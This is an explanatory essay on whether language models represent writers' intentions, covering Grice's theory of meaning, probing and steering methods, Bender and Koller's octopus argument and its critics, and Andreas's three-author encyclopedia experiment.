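# Do language models represent what writers mean? The agent-model hypothesis and its evidence

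## Writers' intentions, and how to look for them in a language model

A language model is a computer program that assigns a probability to every word that might come next in a passage. It learns to do this from an enormous quantity of existing writing. People produced most of that writing for reasons, such as getting a refund or winning votes, but the training data mostly doesn't include those reasons. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Jacob Andreas (2022) proposed the agent-model hypothesis, which holds that predicting a passage well leads a model to infer, roughly and in part, the beliefs, desires and intentions of its likely writer, and that those inferences help to determine the words it predicts. The rival view is that a model relies only on regularities among words and has no internal representation of the writer.

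Choosing between these views requires a fairly precise definition of a writer's intention. It also requires a way to look for one inside a language model, whose reports about itself are only more predicted text.

### What a speaker means

The standard account of communicative intention comes from the philosopher Paul Grice's *Meaning* (1957), which begins by separating two uses of the verb "to mean". Spots mean measles, and three rings on the bell of a bus mean that the bus is full. If the spots mean measles, the patient must have measles, but the bus may not be full, because the conductor who rang the bell may have made a mistake. Unlike the spots, the rings also come from someone who meant something by them. Grice wanted to explain what it is for a person to mean something in this way.

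Grice built up his account of speaker meaning in steps. First, the speaker must intend to produce some effect in an audience, typically a belief. This isn't enough, because someone who leaves B's handkerchief near the scene of a murder intends the detective to believe that B did it, but has not told the detective anything, and the trick fails if the detective sees through it. So the speaker must also intend the audience to recognise the intention. Grice found this insufficient as well. When Herod presents Salome with the head of John the Baptist, he openly intends her to believe that John is dead, but he has not *said* so, because the head would convince her whatever he intended.

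The audience's recognition of the speaker's intention must also help produce the effect. Grice compares showing Mr X a photograph of another man being too familiar with Mrs X to drawing him a picture of the same scene. The photograph would make Mr X suspicious even if he found it by accident, but the drawing gives him no reason to believe anything unless he thinks the person who drew it intended to inform him and wasn't just doodling. So a speaker means something by an utterance when the speaker intends it to have an effect on an audience, intends the audience to recognise this intention, and intends that recognition to help produce the effect. To ask what the speaker meant is to ask what effect the speaker intended.

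The effect a speaker intends need not be a belief. It can be an action, as when a policeman waves at a driver to make him stop. The policeman means something by the wave, but he would not mean anything by standing in the road to stop the car. A speaker may also have aims that are not part of what he means. If a salesman tells a customer a fact in order to make a sale, he means the fact, and the sale is a further aim. A language model could in principle track what a writer means but miss the writer's further aims, or the reverse.

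Some of the known counterexamples to Grice matter for written text. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning and Communication* lists a student who gives an examiner the date of Waterloo, which the examiner already knows, a person writing a diary, and a railway employee who reads out departures without caring whether any passenger believes them. All of them mean something, but none fits Grice's formula. Work on language models generally uses a looser definition, in which communicative intent is what a writer or speaker is trying to bring about in an audience by producing an utterance. This definition covers the student, who wants the examiner to see that he knows the date, but not the diarist. Most experiments look for even less, and Andreas describes the representations in the studies he collects as narrow slices, useful for specific tasks.

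Sentences also have a conventional meaning, which belongs to the words rather than to the speaker. When a guest says "It is cold in here" to a host standing beside an open window, the sentence conventionally means that the temperature is low, but the guest means that the host should shut the window. A plumber who says the same words on the telephone while inspecting a dead boiler may mean only what the sentence means. Grice took the speaker's meaning to be more basic, so that a sentence means what it does because of what people standardly intend by it. He elaborated this theory in later papers, including one from 1969, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* records. In the 1969 paper he allowed that speakers use the established meaning of a sentence to convey their intentions.

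What someone's words mean can differ from what they intend by accident as well as by design. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, imagine a Dr X who points at a hospital room and tells a nurse that "she" should have her medication in two hours, unaware that his watch has stopped and that two patients have swapped rooms. The nurse who treats the wrong patient at the wrong time has followed his words correctly, but he had a different patient and a different time in mind.

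Hearers bridge such gaps with context. Grice observes that a man who calls for a pump at a fire does not want a bicycle pump, and hearers can tell this from his obvious purpose. They likewise use the open window to understand the guest's request. A language model trained on text has no access to the window itself, only to any mention of it in the text. Andreas acknowledges that critics often cite this lack of direct evidence as a reason to think models cannot learn the goal-directed side of language at all.

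### What a language model computes

Formally, a language model is a conditional probability distribution

p(x_i | x_1 … x_{i−1}),

where x_1 … x_{i−1} are the tokens so far and x_i is the next one. A token is a word or a piece of a word. After "It is cold in", a model might give "here" a probability of 0.3, "the" 0.2 and "arithmetic" next to nothing. The probability of a whole passage is the product of these conditional probabilities, one for each token. To generate text, a program draws a token from the distribution, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer passage.

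In training, the model processes real passages, and an algorithm adjusts its parameters to give the actual next token a higher probability. This procedure is defined without reference to writers. A model with only this training is called a base model. Developers usually turn it into an assistant through further training, called post-training. In the method that Stone and Stojnić describe, people rate possible outputs, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the developers adjust the language model towards outputs that the reward model scores highly.

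An assistant that appears to grasp what a user wants could have learned to do so from predicting human writing or from later training on human approval, and only the first would support the hypothesis as Andreas argues for it. The sample completions that open his paper are hard to attribute to one or the other, because they come from text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that had already been trained to follow instructions. In one pair, the model writes a correct prediction for a physicist about how a bowling ball and a leaf fall in a vacuum, and a wrong one for a person new to the demonstration.

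### Representing an intention, using it, having it

Saying that a model "knows what the writer wants" can mean three things. It can mean that the model represents the writer's intention, meaning that something in its internal state varies with it. It can mean that the model uses this representation, so that its predictions would change if the representation did. Or it can mean that the model has an intention itself.

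A detective works out that an art forger wants to humiliate a particular museum, so she has the museum's next purchase watched. She represents the forger's aim and uses it, but doesn't have that aim herself. Her colleague, who doesn't have it either, writes the same motive in the case file but uses a map of past sales to decide where to send officers. He represents the aim without using it.

Andreas claims that some models, on some occasions, represent writers' intentions and use those representations. He does not claim that the models have communicative intentions of their own. He describes a small model, trained on text by authors who disagree, that can imitate any one of them but has no communicative intent as a whole. Stone and Stojnić treat whether a chatbot's *words* mean anything as a separate question. On their view, "Madrid is the capital of Spain" can have its ordinary meaning and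 be true when a chatbot produces it, whether or not the chatbot means anything by it.

### Reading a model's activations

To find out what a model represents, researchers mainly use probes. As a language model processes a passage, each of its layers turns each token into a long list of numbers, the activations. A probe is a small classifier that tries to read some property off those numbers. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, sets out the general procedure, which would go like this for the guest at the window:

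1. Collect a few thousand short scenes that end with somebody saying "It is cold in here". Label a scene z = 1 if the speaker wants something done and z = 0 if the speaker is only reporting.
2. Run every scene through the language model, leaving its parameters alone, and record the activations h at a chosen layer on the last token.
3. Fit the probe on some of the scenes. A linear probe has the form p(z = 1 | h) = σ(w · h + b), where w holds one weight for each activation, b is a constant, and σ squeezes the total into a number between 0 and 1.
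4. Test the probe on the remaining scenes.

If the probe does well on the remaining scenes, h carries information about z. But the text carries that information too, or nobody could have labelled the scenes from it. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that if the activations preserve the text without loss, a sufficiently powerful probe with enough examples can learn any task from them. The probe could therefore do well by inferring z from the text preserved in h, even if the model had not inferred z.

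Hewitt and Liang devised a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. Their task was to label each word in a collection of English sentences with its part of speech. They also made a random version, in which they gave each word in the vocabulary one of the same 45 labels at random and kept that label wherever the word occurred. A probe can learn the random version only by memorising which label goes with which word. They call the difference between a probe's accuracy on the real version and on the random one its selectivity. On activations from ELMo, a 2018 language model, a probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% on the real labels and 92.8% on the random ones, while a linear probe scored 97.2% and 71.2%. The hidden-layer probe's selectivity is only 4.5 points, compared with 26.0 for the linear probe, so its high accuracy is poor evidence about ELMo. On another task, finding the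 word that each word depends on grammatically, the hidden-layer probe did slightly better on the random version than on the real one.

Belinkov notes that it is less clear how to apply this control to properties of whole sentences, and a writer's intention is a property of at least a whole sentence. The obvious substitute is to shuffle the labels among texts and retrain the probe, but what this can rule out depends on what the shuffle leaves in place. *Refit the Probe* (2026) shuffled labels across whole sequences. The control probes averaged between 49.8% and 50.2% on a two-way task on which the real probes reached almost 100%. This result is some evidence against leaks between training and test data. We learn less from it about what information the real probes use, because shuffling so thoroughly also breaks the link between the labels and any shortcut those probes might have used.

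A stricter control shuffles the labels but leaves the suspected shortcut available to the probe. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to separate internal states that led a model to recover an answer from states that did not. Success rates varied with a state's position, so a probe could have scored well by detecting the position and predicting its usual outcome. One control therefore shuffled labels only among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the main layers still outscored their controls, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other, on a measure where chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. For the cold room, the equivalent would be to shuffle labels only among scenes that mention a window.

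Researchers also train the same probe on a copy of the network with random parameters. Belinkov reports that probes can decode a significant amount from such a copy, even though it has learned nothing. This is possible because even random parameters give different words different activations. Only the probe's improvement on the trained model over the random copy can be attributed to training.

The remaining comparison is with a simple classifier that uses no neural network and is trained only on counts of words and short phrases. *False Sense of Security* (2025) used this comparison to test probes for malicious requests. If the classifier does about as well as the probe, the probe may be picking up surface patterns and not harmful meaning. This control probably matters most for writers' intentions, because people who want different things tend to use different words. Letters of complaint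 often contain the word "refund", for example, and a probe that detects complaints from that word gives no reason to think that the model represents a dissatisfied customer. The model may still have such a representation when the probe does no better than the word counts, but the probe's accuracy is not evidence of it.

### From decoding to use

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that probing flourished between 2016 and 2019 and revealed many kinds of information in activations, but they urge care in drawing conclusions from its presence. A probe that passes every control above shows that the information is there, but not that the model uses it. Researchers train the probe separately, after the language model, and the model does not use the probe in its computation. Similarly, a statistician could estimate the day's temperature from an ice-cream kiosk's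 takings, even though the till does not use the temperature to add up prices.

Belinkov's review shows that this worry arises in practice. Ravichander and colleagues trained models on data in which a property never varied, which made it useless for the task, and found that probes could still learn to predict it. Elazar and colleagues removed properties such as parts of speech from a model's activations and found that removing an easily decoded property could make little difference to word prediction. More encouragingly, Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe for grammatical number to alter a model's activations, and the model improved on sentences that test whether verbs agree with their subjects. Whether a model uses what a probe finds seems to vary by property, so each property needs its own intervention.

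Steering is the most direct intervention. The researcher first finds a direction in the space of activations that corresponds to the property, either from the probe's weights or by subtracting one average from another:

v = (mean of h over scenes with z = 1) − (mean of h over scenes with z = 0).

Then, while the model processes a new scene, the researcher replaces h with h + αv, where α sets the size of the change, and compares the model's predictions with and without it. If v carries the difference between a request and a report, a change towards "request" should make "so he closed the window" a more probable continuation and "so he noted the temperature" a less probable one. It should leave the grammar and the rest of the scene mostly unchanged. A large enough change in almost any direction will disturb the output, so random vectors of the same length are a sensible comparison.

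Even a clean result shows only that moving the activations along v *can* change the predictions, and the push may have put the model in a state that no ordinary text would produce. To test whether the model normally relies on the property, a researcher can remove the direction and see whether predictions get worse. If they don't, the model may not use the property, or the same information may remain along other directions. *Refit the Probe* makes this point in its subtitle, "Single-Direction Ablation Is Not a Necessity Test". Elazar and colleagues removed several directions by training a probe, deleting what it had found, and repeating the process on what was left.

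## The octopus argument that intent cannot be learned from text

Searching a language model for writers' intentions makes sense only if the model could have learned something about them from text. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, two computational linguists, argued in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020; NLU is natural language understanding) that it could not. If they are right, Andreas's hypothesis fails, and no probing experiments are needed to show it. The paper won the best thematic paper prize at that year's conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics, and most of its readers focused on a thought experiment about an octopus that taps a cable.

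### The octopus and the bear

By form, Bender and Koller mean anything observable about language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file or movements of the mouth. They define meaning as a relation

M ⊆ E × I,

where E is the set of expressions in a language and I is the set of communicative intents. M contains the pair (e, i) when speakers can use the expression e to convey the intent i. "It is cold in here" belongs to several pairs, one with the wish that somebody would shut the window and another with a plain report of the temperature. To understand an utterance is to get from e to the i that the speaker had in mind, and on their account that i concerns something outside language.

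In the thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other text messages through an undersea cable. An extremely intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O has never seen the islands and knows no English at first, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns, and in time it learns to predict B's replies. Then it disconnects B and answers A in B's place.

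O handles small talk well. One day A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks what B thinks of it. O might pass as B by sending a compliment like those B used to send, but Bender and Koller say that the reply would have meaning only because A read meaning into it. Later an angry bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to defend herself with them. O has only ever encountered messages, never bears or sticks, so it can't reason about her situation or give useful advice.

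### The argument in steps

Bender and Koller do not number their premises, but the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Meaning is the relation between expressions and the communicative intents that speakers use them to convey.
2. Those intents concern things outside language.
3. A language model's training data contain expressions, but neither the intents nor the things they concern.
4. A learner that has only expressions cannot work out the rest from them.
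5. So a language model cannot learn meaning from its training data.

People who cite the argument often conflate three conclusions: that intent is absent from the data, that nobody could infer it from the data, and that a system trained on text cannot connect words to things. Suppose a historian has a bundle of letters from a lost city. None of them comes with a note of its author's purpose, but she can infer that one author wanted a debt repaid. She still couldn't use the letters' word for a coin to pick that coin out of a tray. The example doesn't refute premise 4, because the historian can already read and O can't, but it does show that premise 4 needs support beyond the fact that intent is missing from the data.

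### Meaning as intent

Much of the conclusion follows from the definition of meaning in premise 1. *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) points out that if understanding means associating forms with intents, a system that deals only in forms by definition does not understand. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) calls the proof convincing under some mainstream definitions of meaning but not all. It also objects to how later researchers have used the proof. Utama and colleagues, for example, cited it to motivate a new regularisation technique (a way of constraining a model during training), but a model trained this way still has only form to learn from.

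Magnus Sahlgren and Fredrik Carlsson (2021), in *The Singleton Fallacy*, reject the definition. They argue that "meaning" and "understanding" each cover many phenomena, and that critics of language models wrongly treat each as a single thing that the models lack. They also doubt that intent is what makes words meaningful. They worry that this explanation puts a homunculus inside the speaker, a little person who already means things, and leaves the homunculus unexplained.

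Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill (2022) argue in *Meaning without Reference in Large Language Models* that much of a concept's meaning lies in its conceptual role, or how it relates to other concepts. "Perpetual motion machine" refers to nothing, yet anyone who knows the phrase can explain why a patent office would reject one. Since conceptual role depends on relations among internal states, Piantadosi and Hill conclude that we have to examine those states to tell whether a model has meanings, because we cannot tell from its training data or training objective.

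Both replies somewhat weaken the sweeping claim that language models have no meaning at all, but they support the agent-model hypothesis less than they seem to. A model could relate "refund" correctly to "receipt", "shop" and "complaint" and still not represent whether the writer of a particular letter wants a refund. And if intent were an empty notion, that would also undermine a hypothesis about models inferring it. Andreas needs something like premise 1, with intent as an ordinary variable that helps determine what a person writes. So it seems best here to accept Bender and Koller's definition and question the other premises.

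### Intent missing from the data and from the output

Premise 2 is a little too strong, since an editor who asks an author to delete a comma has an intention about language, but this matters little to the argument. Premise 3 is true of ordinary text if we read the premise strictly. A writer may state their purpose in a letter, as in "I am writing to ask for a refund," but a reader who knows no English would see only marks in that sentence too.

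Premise 3 is less true of the assistants people use. Cheng and Cotterell (2026) note in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora* that post-training on human preferences adds a signal about whether communication succeeded, which raw text doesn't contain. The argument therefore applies most directly to base models.

A year after the octopus argument, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) made the related claim, in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, that the text a language model generates is not grounded in communicative intent, in any model of the world, or in any model of the reader's state of mind. They called such a model a stochastic parrot because it strings together linguistic forms based on how likely they are to combine in its training data, without reference to meaning. They also warned that people tend to see meaning where there is none, and that this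 misleads both researchers and the public.

Even if a model has no intentions of its own, it may still represent other people's, as the detective represented the forger's. The further claim that the text isn't grounded in any model of the world or of the reader is about what is inside the system, so the absence of intent from the output can't establish it. Whether the output has a meaning of its own is a separate dispute.

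Bender's view has changed little since. In slides for a lecture, Bender (2026) describes the octopus as an intelligent learner that acquires only patterns in form. She adds that comparisons with children are misleading, because children learn language in socially rich interactions. She told an audience at Harvey Mudd College that when a model's output is correct, "that is just by chance", and compared it to a Magic 8 ball, according to The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a ‘stochastic parrot’*. Taken literally, this is false of any model that answers questions correctly much more often than a random guesser would. She may mean that models aren't trained to produce true statements. That is fairer to say of a base model, but such a model could still have learned something about the people who wrote the text.

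### Connecting words to things

Most of the octopus story's force comes from its examples about objects, such as coconuts and bears, rather than from anything about intentions. O couldn't tell a coconut from a mango if it were shown both. Philosophers call this the grounding problem, the task of linking words to what they stand for. A learner might fail at it and still work out fairly well what people want.

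Some replies to the octopus argument appeal to structure. If the relations among a model's internal states mirror the relations among things in the world, the states may represent those things even though the model has never encountered them. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) traces this reply to Søgaard and notes that it answers a slightly different question from Bender and Koller's, which was about understanding language. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) surveys evidence that representations learned separately from different kinds of data, such as text and images, have similar structures, and argues that this undermines the claim that grounding needs explicit sensory supervision. The similarity is relevant, but someone still has to find the right mapping between the two structures, and if they use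 paired examples, those pairs are a form of supervision.

In *To Dissect an Octopus*, a 2020 essay on the paper and the arguments that followed it, Julian Michael asks how much supervision of that kind O would need. Suppose O has worked out from the messages where every colour word falls on the scales from light to dark, warm to cool and saturated to washed out, but doesn't know what those scale words mean. O then comes ashore, and A shows it examples of light, warm and saturated colours and their opposites. O can now use "lavender" correctly, although nobody has shown it anything lavender. Michael concludes that O learned the word partly underwater, from the messages, and partly on land, from A's examples.

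Bender accepted something close to this in the conference's online chat. She wrote that the patterns of language contain much information, so a learner that gets a "toe hold" somewhere could in principle learn a lot from them. She wouldn't say that this was easy or that such systems existed. Michael thinks the toehold might be quite small. If so, the learner still needs something besides text, but it may learn most of what it knows from text.

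Bender and Koller limit their argument to learning from form alone. They accept that a system could conceivably learn meaning if its text came with some kind of grounding data, to the extent that those data represent communicative intent. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) reads them as allowing that data from several media might change the situation, especially if O could cooperate with the islanders on shared scenarios and topics. A model trained on captioned photographs and recorded speech as well as text therefore falls outside the argument as they state it.

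A model can escape the argument without learning intentions, though. A photograph of a coconut shows what "coconut" applies to, but not whether A wants praise for her catapult or help with the design. Images mostly help connect words to things, so a model trained on them could learn that connection and still be bad at telling what people want. Recorded speech should help more with intentions, because tone of voice often reveals irony or alarm. Success by a model trained on images or speech is also poor evidence about what text alone can teach.

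### Whether the octopus would fail

Bender and Koller predict from their thesis that a system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive test. In appendices to the paper, they tested GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, with prompts about the bear and with simple sums. Its advice was mostly incoherent, and its answers to the sums were wrong or missing. They argued that simple arithmetic was beyond any pure language model, not just GPT-2.

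Evidence against the prediction about arithmetic appeared almost immediately. Michael reports that the blogger Gwern Branwen tried several of the prompts on GPT-3, GPT-2's successor, and it got the sums right. It also gave reasonable advice about the bear, but this is weaker evidence. The bear was supposed to test whether O could cope with something new, and GPT-3's training text almost certainly included advice on handling wildlife. Gwern also had to engineer his prompt carefully to get that advice.

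It is also hard to test a base model by asking it questions. O is tested on imitating B, which is what it learned to do, but GPT-2 learned to continue web pages, where the most likely continuation need not be true or helpful. People write "pigs fly" more often than "pigs walk", because readers already know that pigs walk. Michael gives the example of BERT, a model that fills in missing words. Allyson Ettinger tested it on sentences with and without "not", and its top two guesses for "A robin is not a _____" were "robin" and "bird". This could show that BERT doesn't understand negation, or that a model that predicts words has no particular reason to prefer true sentences. But the second explanation could excuse almost any failure, so defenders of language models shouldn't rely on it too much.

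Michael thinks the bear and the catapult were illustrations, not diagnostic tests. Bender wrote in the chat that the point was what was missing from O's input, not really whether O could fool A. Koller's behavioural claim was that "unrestricted communication will eventually expose" that the learner hadn't learned meaning. As Michael observes, this implies only that there is some test the learner would fail. However many tests a model passes, there could always be another that it would fail. A model may also fail a test for reasons unrelated to meaning. I doubt anyone could settle the dispute with such tests, which is a reason to look at a model's internal states as well as its answers.

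### Inferring an intention nobody recorded

That leaves premise 4, on which the case against Andreas depends. Michael points out that the reasoning "it isn't in the data, so nobody can learn it" would rule out learning any latent variable, meaning any quantity that shaped the data without appearing in them. Statisticians routinely estimate such quantities. For example, a shop might have ten years of daily umbrella sales figures but no record of the weather. A hidden Markov model assumes that each day has an unseen state, which depends on the state of the day before and affects that day's sales. Fitting the model to the sales figures could reveal two states, how long each tends to last, and how many umbrellas sell in each. Nothing in the fitted model would link either state to the word "rain", but a few labelled days would be enough to do so. Michael cautions that whoever chose the model has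 already made a strong assumption about what sort of hidden state there is to find.

Bender and Koller's own programming example shows how text might supply some of that help. They describe a language model that is trained on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, and then asked to run a program. They say it would have no chance, because code without inputs and outputs doesn't show how to execute it. They acknowledge that the code on GitHub contains unit tests, which state what a function should return for a given input, but they argue that a learner could use these only if its developers had equipped it to identify and interpret them.

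Michael disagrees. A unit test may contain the line `assertEquals(f(x), …)`, and to predict what fills the gap, a model generally has to work out the value of f(x). Running the function then becomes part of predicting the next token, with no special mechanism added. Ordinary writing has rough counterparts. A novelist says what a character wants and then has her speak, and a letter asking for a refund may appear next to the reply that grants it.

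A preference for simple explanations could also help. *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus* (Guerzhoy, 2024) discusses how to teach the debate, and its title suggests a reply to the octopus argument. The simplest explanation for years of messages may be that two creatures with wants and worries are sending them, and a learner that prefers simple explanations might arrive at an equivalent one.

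But a learner can fit the messages well and still infer the wrong causes. Programmers choose which outputs to test, and if their choices are systematically biased, a learner may be unable to separate the bias from how Java works. If A only ever mentions the cold when she is lonely, O could think she is remarking on the weather when she is asking for company. It would still predict her messages well until her habits changed. To tell the two apart, O might have to intervene and see how she responds. So premise 4 is too strong as a general principle, but text may still leave some intentions undetermined.

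Cheng and Cotterell put a number on how much an utterance leaves undetermined. Let W be the meaning a speaker intends, U the utterance, and C the context, which includes the earlier conversation as well as the physical and social setting. Entropy, written H, measures uncertainty in bits. The uncertainty about W that remains after hearing U alone splits into two parts:

H(W | U) = H(W | U, C) + I(W; C | U).

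H(W | U, C) is the ambiguity that remains even in context, and I(W; C | U) is what the context would have cleared up. If there are k possible meanings, the probability p of recovering the right one from any representation of the utterance satisfies

p ≤ 1 − [H(W | U) − h(p)] / log₂(k − 1),

where h(p) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability p. Suppose "It is cold in here" could be a request to shut the window, a request for a jumper, a complaint about the landlord or a plain report, all equally likely, and that only the context tells them apart. Then H(W | U) is 2 bits, k is 4, and the largest p that satisfies the inequality is 0.25. No amount of training data can beat a blind guess among the four.

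In one experiment, Cheng and Cotterell used 904,996 short lines of Chinese television subtitles. Mandarin speakers often drop a pronoun when the situation makes it obvious, and 20.3% of the lines had a dropped pronoun. The researchers tried to recover which of 12 pronouns was intended from a model's activations on each line. They estimated that the highest achievable accuracy was about 93%. A simple rule that picks the pronoun in the line, or "I" if there is none, scored 85%, and none of the six models did considerably better. Three of the models had also been trained on images, but this didn't help much without the scene itself.

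This supports Bender and Koller's point that utterances cut off from their context can lose a lot of what speakers intend, but it doesn't support premise 4. The same ceiling would apply to a person who saw only the subtitle, and a language model usually has the preceding text, which Cheng and Cotterell count as context. They suggest that successes such as those Andreas collects may come from cases where the wording carries a lot of information about the intended meaning. Their ceiling also concerns what someone could decode from a representation, and they leave open whether a model uses that information.

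Statisticians routinely infer unobserved causes from their effects, and the octopus argument contains no reason to treat writers' intentions as an exception. How well a model can infer those intentions depends on how much a passage reveals about its writer and how much of that the model learns by predicting words. Both are partly empirical questions, and the answers may well differ between a reviewer's opinion of a film and an islander's plans for a coconut.

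## The three-author encyclopedia and the definition of an agent model

Andreas divides his hypothesis into two claims. C1 is that current models, while predicting the next word, "sometimes infer approximate, partial representations" of the beliefs, desires and intentions of the agent who produced the text so far, and of other agents the text mentions. C2 is that these representations, once inferred, are causally linked to the model's predictions, and so bear the same relation to the text it generates as an intentional agent's state bears to what that agent says.

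C1 is a modest claim because one clear case would make it true, even for a model that misjudged most writers, so it also matters how often models make such inferences and about which states. C2 requires that altering a model's representation of a belief change its text in the ways that a change in the belief would change a person's writing. For example, a cook who came to believe that garlic is poisonous would change her recipes, shopping lists and advice to guests, and altering a model's representation of that belief should have similar effects.

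Andreas denies that either claim makes language models human-like in general. He says that when a model simulates goal-directed behaviour, it has beliefs and goals in the sense that a robot's planning software has them. That software stores an estimate of where things are and a description of where they should end up, and an engineer can find a fault in either without deciding whether the robot has a mind.

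### An encyclopedia by authors who disagree

To show both claims at work in a world simple enough to check, Andreas invented an encyclopedia. Its articles consist of propositions such as "cats are mammals" and "elephants are not small". A-type authors believe the propositions in a set A, and B-type authors believe those in a different set B. O-type authors believe everything in both sets, even where the propositions contradict each other. One author writes each article, by drawing at random from the propositions that he or she believes:

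P_i ~ Uniform({A, B, A ∪ B}),
X_i1, …, X_i10 ~ P_i.

Here P_i is the set that the author of article i believes, and X_i1 to X_i10 are the article's ten propositions.

Andreas generated 10,000 articles, each with start and end markers but no author label, and trained an LSTM on them. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) is an older kind of neural network that reads one token at a time. Its only record of what it has read is a list of numbers, called the hidden state, that it carries forward from token to token.

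Articles sampled from the trained model looked like the work of individual authors. Of these, 31% were consistent with an A-type author, 33% with a B-type author, and 36% only with an O-type author. A linear probe on the hidden state at the fifth token correctly identified the author's type in 98% of held-out articles. These results are Andreas's evidence for C1. For C2, he averaged the hidden states from A-type articles and started the model from that average. The model then generated A-type propositions 89% of the time, and the remaining samples were O-type.

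### The inference behind the next proposition

To see how good those figures are, suppose that A and B contain ten propositions each and have none in common. (Andreas specifies only that the two sets differ.) The three types of author are equally likely.

An A-type author picks any given proposition in A with probability 1/10, and an O-type author, who has twenty to choose from, picks it with probability 1/20. If the first k propositions all come from A, the author can't be B-type. By Bayes' rule, with the equal starting probabilities cancelling out,

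P(A-type | k propositions from A) = (1/10)^k / [(1/10)^k + (1/20)^k] = 1/(1 + 2^−k).

The next proposition can come from B only if the author is O-type, and then it does so half the time:

P(next from B) = ½ × 2^−k/(1 + 2^−k) = 1/[2(2^k + 1)].

| Propositions so far, all from A | Probability of an A-type author | Probability that the next comes from B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| 2 | 4/5 | 1/10 |
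| 3 | 8/9 | 1/18 |
| 5 | 32/33 | 1/66 |

A model that uses only the last proposition can't improve in this way. Its estimate for B stays at 1/6 however many propositions from A came before. It would keep to one set for a whole article with probability (5/6)^9, or about 19%. Roughly 10% of its articles would be consistent with an A-type author, 10% with a B-type author and 81% only with an O-type author. A perfect predictor would produce 33.4%, 33.4% and 33.3%. Andreas's LSTM came much closer to the perfect predictor, so it must have combined evidence from across the article, at least if his encyclopedia resembled this one. Occasional slips would explain its small surplus of O-type articles, because a single proposition from B turns an A-type article into an O-type one.

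The probe's accuracy was close to the best possible. If each proposition is one token, a classifier at the fifth token has seen five propositions. An O-type author begins one in sixteen articles with five propositions from the same set, and at that point the text looks the same as an A- or B-type author's. The best possible classifier gets these articles wrong and all the others right, for an accuracy of 47/48, or 97.9%.

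### A count or an author

A short program could predict as well as the Bayesian calculation by keeping two running totals, a for propositions from A and b for propositions from B. If both are above zero, it predicts that the next proposition is equally likely to come from either set. If only one is above zero, it uses that total as k in the formula above. A probe could read the author's type from the totals with 98% accuracy at the fifth proposition, and if the program started with a = 5 and b = 0, it would continue mostly with propositions from A. It would pass every test that Andreas gave the LSTM, even if its programmer had never thought about authors.

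The hidden variable could also be the topic rather than the author. Suppose one careful person wrote the whole encyclopedia, and a third of the articles are about animals, a third about plants and a third about both. The text could have exactly the same statistics. A model trained on it would then learn what Andreas's model learned, but we would say it had inferred the topic.

Someone could object that the two totals are themselves a representation of the author. The objection has some merit in this small world, because authors differ only in which propositions they draw on. Once a model has the probabilities of the three types, it has nothing more about the author to represent. The disagreement becomes substantial when writers differ in many ways at once. In that case, several criteria might distinguish a representation of a writer from a convenient statistic.

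Andreas's own criterion is causal, since C2 requires the representation to affect the text as a writer's state would. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) makes a related criterion precise, using the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that turns camera images into motor commands. The robot uses a world model if its computation factors through a simplified state, such as its position on a floor plan, so that the images determine the state and the state determines the commands. The definition also requires that this state not be a trivial consequence of the data or the task. The program with two totals easily meets the first condition. The encyclopedia example less clearly meets the second, because there is only one hidden thing to infer, and any good predictor will contain some equivalent of it.

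Causal role is an especially weak test for an agent model when the experimenter replaces an LSTM's whole hidden state, because that state is the only route from earlier text to later text. A state typical of A-type articles should produce more A-type text whether it encodes an author, a topic or a pair of totals. The 89% figure does show that the information the probe found lies in a state that controls the output, but it doesn't separate the effect of the author's type from the effect of everything else in that state.

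Reuse across tasks is a more demanding test. Suppose the encyclopedia's authors also differ in fifty habits, including how they spell "colour", whether they hyphenate and how they feel about cats. A model could learn 1,225 separate associations, one for each pair of habits, or it could learn one variable for the author and link each of the fifty habits to it. If altering one internal variable changed the spelling, the hyphens and the remarks about cats together, in the combinations that real authors show, that variable would be functioning as a representation of the author. A topic variable would be unlikely to affect the spelling, but a house-style variable might, so even this test requires checking what else could link the habits.

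A model may or may not meet the remaining criterion, generalisation to new situations. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, studied a setup very like the encyclopedia. They trained small transformers, the kind of network behind most current language models, on sequences of rolls from biased dice. Each sequence came from one die in a fixed set, with no label identifying the die. An A-type author in the encyclopedia is in effect a twenty-sided die that never lands on ten of its faces.

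After training, the hidden state h_t at position t was approximately

h_t ≈ μ_t + Σ_k β_{t,k} θ_k + ν_{s_t},

where μ_t is the average state at that position, ν_{s_t} encodes the current roll, and θ_k is a direction that belongs to die k. The weights β_{t,k} add up to one, and they came close to the Bayesian probability that die k had produced the sequence. In the encyclopedia's terms, the network held a blend of its known authors, weighted by how likely each was. When the rolls came from a die outside the stock, the network could often rely instead on how frequently each face had come up, and it held this information in a nearly separate set of directions. The second method emerged only if training had included enough different dice. So a single network can contain both an author-like variable and a count, and researchers can tell by experiment which one is governing a prediction.

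Suppose a new writer joins the encyclopedia and draws on A for 80% of her propositions and on B for the rest. After eight propositions from A and two from B, a model limited to the original three types has to classify her as O-type, so it assigns B a probability of 1/2 for the next proposition. A simple frequency count gives the correct probability, 1/5. Success with a new kind of writer can therefore be evidence that a language model is counting frequencies.

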